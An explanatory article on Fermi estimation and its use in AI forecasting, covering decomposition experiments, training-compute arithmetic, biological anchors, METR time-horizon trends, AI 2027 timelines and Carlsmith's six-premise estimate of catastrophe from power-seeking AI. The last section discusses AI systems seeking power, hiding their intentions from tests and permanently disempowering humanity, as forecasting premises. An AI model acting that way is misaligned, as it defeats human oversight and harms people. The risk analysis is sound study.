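# Fermi estimation in AI forecasting and in estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

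## What a Fermi estimate is and when splitting a question helps

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer to a numerical question, made by splitting the unknown quantity into factors, guessing each one and multiplying the guesses. The goal is to get within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the truth. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was unusually good at it. Forecasters of artificial intelligence use it to estimate how much computation goes into training a system, when more capable systems will arrive, and p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most of these estimates can't be checked against a known answer, so the case for the method rests largely on how well it performs on questions that can.

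The best-known example is from July 16, 1945, when Fermi watched the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, from ten miles away in the New Mexico desert. He described his method in a memorandum, *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, now on the Atomic Archive website. The blast of air reached him about 40 seconds after the explosion, and he dropped small pieces of paper from six feet up before, during and after it passed. There was no wind, so he could measure how far the blast moved them, which was about 2½ meters. He estimated that ten thousand tons of TNT, or 10 kilotons, would produce the same blast.

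The official yield was 21 kilotons for many years, and *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) still treats that as the established total. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, analyzed thirteen samples of the glass that the fireball made from desert sand and estimated 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. Fermi's estimate was too low by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Part of the gap is not really a mistake, because paper responds only to moving air and some of the bomb's energy left as radiation.

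Fermi never explained how he converted the paper's movement into kilotons, but Katz (2021) reconstructs a likely method in *Fermi at Trinity*. A shift of 2½ meters implies a peak air speed of about 3.4 meters per second. Combined with the thickness of the wave and the distance, that speed implies about 1.5 kilotons of energy in the blast wave. According to theory familiar at Los Alamos, about 15 percent of a bomb's energy would still be in the wave at that range, which gives a total of 10 kilotons (1.5 divided by 0.15). A numerical calculation from the same period, which may or may not have existed by the day of the test, implied a share of about 1.6 percent. Katz notes that Fermi would have arrived at an impossible 90 kilotons or so if he had relied on it, so one wrong factor would have ruined the answer even though the measurement was just as good.

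The standard classroom example is to estimate how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The estimator first defines the quantity, for example as full-time tuners within the city limits, and then splits it into factors that can be guessed separately. The number of tuners equals the number of households, times the share that own a piano, times the tunings each piano gets in a year, divided by the tunings one tuner can do in a year. Chicago has roughly a million households. Suppose that 2.5 to 10 percent of them own a piano, that each piano gets between half a tuning and two tunings a year, and that a tuner can do 500 to 2,000 tunings a year. For the middle of each range, estimators usually take the geometric mean (multiply the two ends, then take the square root), because an ordinary average falls too close to the top of a wide range. For a range of 1 to 100, the ordinary average is about 50,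 while the geometric mean is 10. The middle values for the piano example are 5 percent, 1 and 1,000, which give an estimate of 50 tuners.

The last step is to check the estimate a second way. Fifty tuners in a city of 2.7 million is one for every 54,000 people, so a town of 54,000 should keep about one tuner busy, which sounds believable.

Checking an estimate by a second route can also mislead. Sempere (2022), in *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, notes from a class at a summer camp, multiplies whole ranges and then compares the results with published figures. For the number of people in the United Kingdom with covid on August 20, 2022, he guessed 0.1 to 5 percent of the population, or 67,000 to 3.4 million people. As a check, he worked back from daily deaths, using reporting and fatality rates, and got 30,000 to 680,000. The national statistics office, which tested random samples, put the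 number at 1.3 million, which is inside his crude first range but outside the range from the more elaborate check. When two routes disagree, the estimator learns that something is wrong but not which route to trust. For the membership of the Chinese Communist Party, Sempere guessed 5 to 30 million, but the answer is close to 100 million. He had assumed that at most 3 percent of Chinese people belong, and the actual share is more than twice that.

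### Why errors partly cancel

When several guesses are multiplied, their errors accumulate more slowly than one might expect. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the error of the product is the sum of the errors of the guesses. If those errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of guesses. With n guesses, each typically off by a factor of f, the product is typically off by a factor of f raised to the power √n.

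If an estimate multiplies five factors, each typically off by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. "Typically" here means one standard deviation, so about one estimate in three will be off by more than that. If all five guesses are off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. The piano tuner estimate has three uncertain factors, so with independent errors it is typically off by a factor of up to 3.3 in either direction, which gives a range of about 15 to 170 tuners.

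That calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. An estimator who loves pianos may overstate both how many homes have one and how often the owners tune it, and those two errors will compound. Multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors, according to the handbook chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*.

Cancellation also doesn't show that more factors are better. Sempere sketches a proof that they are, but it relies on a ratio that depends on the choice of units. As factors are added, the spread of the estimate's logarithm grows more slowly than its average, so the ratio of spread to average shrinks. But counting people in thousands instead of individually lowers the average of the base-ten logarithm by 3 and leaves the spread unchanged, so the ratio changes even though the guess is equally accurate. The square-root rule still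 holds, but it implies that splitting a question into five factors like those above helps only if a direct guess would typically be off by more than a factor of 4.7. Experiments can test whether direct guesses are that inaccurate.

### Experiments on splitting quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon ran an early test of splitting questions, published as *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975). They gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions with known answers. In each class, a randomly chosen half answered directly, and the other half answered smaller questions that led to the same number. For instance, to estimate how many rolls of Polaroid color film were used in the United States in 1970, the second group estimated the population, the size of a family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids,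 the rolls per owner and the share of film that was color. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the guess and the true value by the smaller, so if the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5.

Splitting the question gave significantly better results in nine of 13 comparisons and worse results in one. It helped most on the questions students knew least about. On the number of American families, which they roughly knew, the median guess was off by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with either method. On pounds of tobacco produced in 1969 (1.8 billion), 64 percent of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of split ones. The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest. In one group, the median direct guess was off by a factor of 831 and the median split guess by a factor of 148,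 which was still too inaccurate to be useful.

Two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether splitting a question helps only when the number is very large and very uncertain. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon, randomly assigned them to direct or split questions, and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Six ran to millions or billions and four were small. The table gives the average factor (geometric mean) by which people were off.

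| Quantity | True value | Direct guess off by | Split guess off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the U.S., square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
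| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of U.S. presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the U.S. per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |

Splitting helped on five of the six large quantities and hurt on three of the four small ones, though some of these differences could be chance. The clear gains are for area, accidents, wheat and the coin, and the only clear loss is for Argentine immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement on large quantities as about 20-fold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them, which is the natural way to compare ratios, gives a median improvement of about 4-fold.

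In the split version of the Argentine question, people had to estimate the population of the United States to reach a number in the low thousands. Their population estimates were typically wrong by a factor of nearly 2. They disagreed about the other parts as widely as they disagreed about the final answer, so splitting had replaced one hard guess with several equally hard ones. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that estimators should split a question only when the target is large and uncertain and the parts are easier to guess than the whole.

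Splitting the question did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who guessed directly expected 39 percent of their answers to fall within 10 percent of the true value, but only 11 percent did. Those who answered split questions expected 33 percent of their answers to be that close, but only 9 percent were.

In both studies the researchers wrote the splits, but forecasters have to devise their own. In a small comparison by Armstrong and colleagues, with 11 people in each group, those who devised their own splits did somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training seems to help. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found that people can learn to build complete and useful splits, but also that one false fact in a good split can seriously bias the result.

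### From quantities to probabilities

The same idea carries over to the probability that several things all happen. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that certain others are true, and the chain rule links them:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose that snow falls tonight with probability 0.4, that the school closes with probability 0.5 if it snows, and that a parent misses work with probability 0.6 if it snows and the school closes. The probability of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. This multiplication is exact even if the events are not independent, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Someone who forgets this might instead use the overall chance that the school closes tomorrow, say 0.2, and the overall chance that the parent misses work, say 0.15, and get 0.012, which is ten times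 too low.

It is doubtful how far the experiments on quantities apply to probabilities. Splitting helped most with enormous numbers that people have no feel for, and a probability never exceeds 1. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small numbers, such as the yearly chance of dying of botulism (about 1 in 100 million), might also count as extreme, but they did not test any.

Direct tests on probabilities are few, and they disagree. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Answers built up from conditional probabilities were more reliable and more accurate than direct ones. People using that technique judge how likely an answer is in light of a single related event, which is closer to averaging over scenarios than to multiplying a chain of steps. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988)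 tested something closer to the chain rule in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, and combined the separate and conditional probabilities these people gave into forecasts of compound events. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than direct ones, meaning that their probabilities were no closer to how often the events happened. There is therefore much less experimental support for splitting a probability than for splitting a large quantity, and a separate objection is that long chains push the answer too low.

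### How the habit spread

The method has caught on despite thin support. Luke Muehlhauser posted a how-to guide on April 11, 2013 on LessWrong, a forum whose members, often called rationalists, try to reason more accurately. The forum's *Fermi Estimation* topic page lists it alongside later guides. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, also adopted the method. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy and similar organizations routinely use such calculations to compare causes, according to the EA Forum's *Fermi estimate* page. Among forecasters, the main advocate has been the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the "superforecasters", people with top records in scored forecasting. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he advises breaking a hard question into parts and separating what one knows from what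 one doesn't, using the piano tuners as his example. Software can now do the arithmetic. Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet, accepts a range in each cell, draws thousands of random values from the ranges and plots the spread of the result.

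## Estimating training compute and arrival dates

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Forecasters count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition. Training compute is a good first example because an estimator can often calculate it in two ways and compare the results. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe both methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

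### Counting operations and counting chip time

A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the model's error. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the signals between the model's layers. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6:

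training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published the inputs for both methods. Under the rule, multiplying 6 by the model's 405 billion parameters and its 15.6 trillion training tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method multiplies chip time by the chips' peak speed and by utilization, the share of that peak they reach. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but they never run at full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, which gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first method's estimate falls within this range.

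Meta's utilization figure, 38 to 43 percent, narrows the range to 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵, 10 to 25 percent above the operation count. The chip hours may include some work outside the main run. Using Meta's figure also makes the check less independent, because developers calculate utilization from a count of the model's operations.

The rule needs more care with newer models, many of which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those parameters count. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model writes many attempts at a task, and training then strengthens whatever earned a high score. Writing an attempt takes about 2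 FLOP per parameter per token, since it needs no backward pass, but outsiders rarely know how many attempts there were or how many the developer threw away.

The leading companies often don't publish parameter counts or the number of training tokens either. If an outsider's guesses at both are typically off by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the compute estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.7, which is still well within an order of magnitude.

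### Biological anchors

To predict an arrival date from compute, a forecaster also has to know how much compute it would take to train an advanced system, and nobody has trained one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount using comparisons from biology. She wanted to predict the arrival of "transformative AI", which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an early review, describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, called hers the most informative forecast he knew on the subject.

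The starting point was a Fermi estimate of the human brain's computing power, which Joe Carlsmith published for Open Philanthropy the same year. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software.

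Cotra's anchors are guesses at how much computation it takes to produce a mind of that kind. The lowest is the computation one brain does while growing up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than people. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 40 times as much. The highest anchor is the computation done by every nervous system in the history of evolution. Nearly all of those belonged to tiny worms, so she multiplied 10²¹ worms by 10⁴ FLOP per second by 10¹⁶ seconds and got 10⁴¹ FLOP. The blogger Scott Alexander gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, but that doesn't match the product of these inputs.

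The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. For those in between, Cotra imagined a neural network about as capable as a brain and asked whether it would have to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. Longer plans need more compute because the network must run for longer before it can learn anything from an attempt. She took a weighted average of the anchors and estimated when developers could afford that much compute. For that she needed growth rates for spending, computation per dollar, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

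Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. She left out the length of training runs, which has also grown. She badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming it would make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year when the actual figure was about 3. Together, her inputs implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, but actual growth was 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

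A simple division shows roughly how much that changed the date. Alexander says training compute has to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. That would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, ending in 2042, or 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, ending in 2032. Cotra's date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending growth to slow. Crox did the fuller calculation with a 2023 version of the model, to which Tom Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's median was 2043, and Epoch's inputs moved it to 2030.

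Cotra based her mistaken estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain per year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task was probably faster than progress toward transformative AI would be. Later research suggested that she should have raised it instead, because researchers had already found most of the easy gains on the older task, while frontier systems still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

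The anchors drew most of the ridicule but hardly affected the forecast date. According to Alexander, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecaster who kept only the human-brain anchor, with a planning horizon of hours to days, would get nearly the same date. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had suspected something similar, arguing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs that were little more than guesses. His main candidate was the falling price of compute, and he mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

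Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, objected to the approach in 2021. He thought the anchors carried no real information about what an AI would need, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant before the predicted date. People learned to build airplanes between 1900 and 1920, and they didn't do it just by using more of the same inputs. He also argued that the date was too late either way. If existing methods worked quickly, advanced AI would come early, and if they were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for something better and probably find it first. Astral Codex Ten credits him with being right about the direction of the error, although progress has so far come mostly from the scaling that Cotra described.

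Even with its stated uncertainty, her forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones that forecasters now consider typical. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, blamed the model's use of fixed values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. The corrected date of 2030 also deserves some suspicion, because agreeing with what other forecasters currently believe is a weaker test than agreeing with something that has happened.

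### Extending a trend in task length

A newer approach extrapolates from a trend in what AI systems can do, rather than from brains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours.

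Suppose someone wants to know when models will manage a task that takes a person a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. That is 167 ÷ 27 = 6.2 times the current horizon of 27 hours. Since 2 to the power 2.6 is about 6.2, the horizon has to double 2.6 more times.

| Length of task | Doublings needed from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
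| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

The faster rate gives a date of about September 2027 for the month-long task, and the slower rate gives mid-2028. For the year-long task the two dates are almost two years apart, so the choice of doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

An error in the starting horizon matters less, because it shifts every date by the same amount. The horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026 METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short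 by a factor of 2.3. This would shift the dates by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate.

Even people close to the data find it hard to use. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That model's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original guess, but METR had moved to a harder set of tasks by then, so the match is only weak evidence that her guess was right.

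Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line, so the finding matters more for interpreting the past trend than for predicting the next few doublings.

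The most serious omission is the difference between test tasks and real work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models heavily on such problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on tasks METR added that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

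Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between test results and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. For the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, estimates derived from METR's tests were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because he had to convert scores on a separate capability index into METR's units. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the comparison is right, the dates for real work would move back by 18 months at the current doubling rate. The delay would be longer if performance on real work is also improving more slowly, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied.

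### The AI 2027 model and its successors

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Alexander also wrote the retrospective on Cotra. When the group published the scenario on April 3, 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for such systems to arrive, although their median dates were somewhat later.

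A supplement on timelines forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its methods projected the time horizon forward until it reached the length the forecasters thought such a system would need. They ran the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a range, and assumed that progress would speed up as AI began to help with research. In some runs the horizon doubled at a constant rate, and in others each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. Critics objected mainly to this accelerating curve.

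If the first doubling of the horizon takes 5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, then n doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. The total never reaches 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The starting point barely matters. A model whose horizon is a thousand times shorter needs about ten more doublings, and going from ten to twenty adds only 11 months, compared with 50 if every doubling took 5 months.

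In June 2025, the blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the forecasters had not justified this curve and that many of the inputs were guesses. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, another forecaster had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the timelines model, accepted some of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and argued that publishing a flawed model is better than leaving the reasoning hidden. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, which can't happen if the doubling time stays constant.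 That supports some acceleration eventually, but not 10 percent per doubling or any particular start date. Lifland had put the chance of the accelerating curve at only 45 percent, and he didn't fully trust the model's output. The model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030.

Progress has since been somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

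The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has also come to rely less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added methods that extend trends in AI companies' revenue and in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The methods forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as an AI so useful that a company would sooner fire its human programmers than give it up.

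The simple version of the uplift method is a Fermi estimate with three inputs. Kokotajlo guessed that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. A survey of Anthropic's staff implied a current uplift of 4, which gives September 2027. Starting from 1.04, the low end of a METR study and roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo found believable, gives spring 2030. Uncertainty about the current uplift alone shifts the estimated date by more than two and a half years.

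The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views.

Their forecasts then changed sharply within three months. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal information estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The next day, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) pointed out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

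Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They responded by re-estimating when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. They tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup gave a median of February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2029. In November, all of them forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

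Filtering the simulations this way relies heavily on the far tail of a model under which the latest result was unexpected. It also depends on a number that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine it.

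## Building a multi-step estimate of AI catastrophe and stating its range

To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, a forecaster can list the steps that lead to it, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith assigns probabilities to six steps, which he calls premises, and their product is about 5 percent.

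### Carlsmith's six premises

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one example, but permanently losing control of the future could also count, even if everyone survived. Carlsmith considers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power in ways that nobody intended, which excludes cases such as people using AI to seize power for themselves. He estimates the risk by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

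| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
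| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. The relevant tasks include science, engineering, hacking and persuasion. He gave the second premise 80 percent because much of the work people want from AI seems to require planning. The other 20 percent is mostly the chance that collections of specialized systems could do that work instead.

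He found the third premise harder to judge. Developers train AI by rewarding behavior they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result, so a system that wouldn't seek power in any situation is probably very hard to build. But developers need only a system that won't seek power in the situations it encounters. Carlsmith also expected tests to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them, unless the systems were hiding their intentions. He thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that 50 years was a long time to make progress.

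If the first three premises hold, dangerous systems will be tempting to use. Carlsmith expected the less careful developers to deploy them and put pressure on the rest. But smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He put the fifth premise lower because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, far short of the defeat of humanity. Still, a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble. He said he had not thought much about the last premise.

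Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the product, because AI could seize power even if one of the premises were false, for example if somebody released a dangerous system by accident. In May 2022 he noted that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He left the six original numbers in place, so readers can't tell which step he had become more worried about.

### Updating the estimate

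A reader who thinks the first two premises have already come true can set both to 100 percent. The product of the other four is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, so the estimate roughly doubles to 10 percent.

This assumes that the other four numbers stay the same, and they probably shouldn't. Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise covers every way the first two could come true by 2070, including an arrival in the 2060s after decades of safety research. If the systems are already here, there was no time for those decades of research, which is a reason to raise the number. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 for something to go wrong. Fast progress would leave less time to respond to warnings, which affects the fourth and fifth premises.

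Evidence could also lower the probabilities. Once the systems exist, researchers can watch how they behave, and they might find that training removes power-seeking fairly well. With the first two premises at 100 percent, raising the third from 40 to 60 percent gives a total of 15 percent, while lowering it to 20 percent gives 5 percent, Carlsmith's original estimate.

### How far the answer moves

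When Carlsmith tried low and high numbers for the six premises, their product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Inputs don't have to be extreme to produce a range that wide. Six premises at 46 percent each give about 1 percent, six at 61 percent give about 5 percent, which is the product of his own numbers, and six at 86 percent give about 40 percent. Carlsmith also reported that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

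Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities that varied far more, from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median of about 3 percent. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with those of three reviewers: the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*.

| Premise | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
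|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are possible | 75% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 0.1% | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 44% |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be possible. His total is tiny mainly because he gave low probabilities to the third and fifth premises. He wanted a better argument that AI would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently. Kokotajlo's product is about 100 times Garfinkel's, and the largest factor in that gap is a fivefold difference on the third premise. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65 percent, higher than his product, and he worried that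 multiplying many stages gives misleadingly low answers.

### Which average to use

Getting a single number from such a wide spread requires choosing an average, and the choice can change the answer several-fold. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow (2022) surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. They set no deadline, and they treated the case where people deliberately give AI a catastrophic task separately. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent.

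Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3 percent, while roughly one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. The geometric mean of all the results was 1.6 percent, which became the essay's headline figure.

The results cluster at the low end because a low answer for one step can reduce the product more than a high answer can raise it. Six steps at 60 percent multiply to 4.7 percent. Lowering one step to 10 percent cuts the product to 0.8 percent, while raising one to 100 percent increases it only to 7.8 percent.

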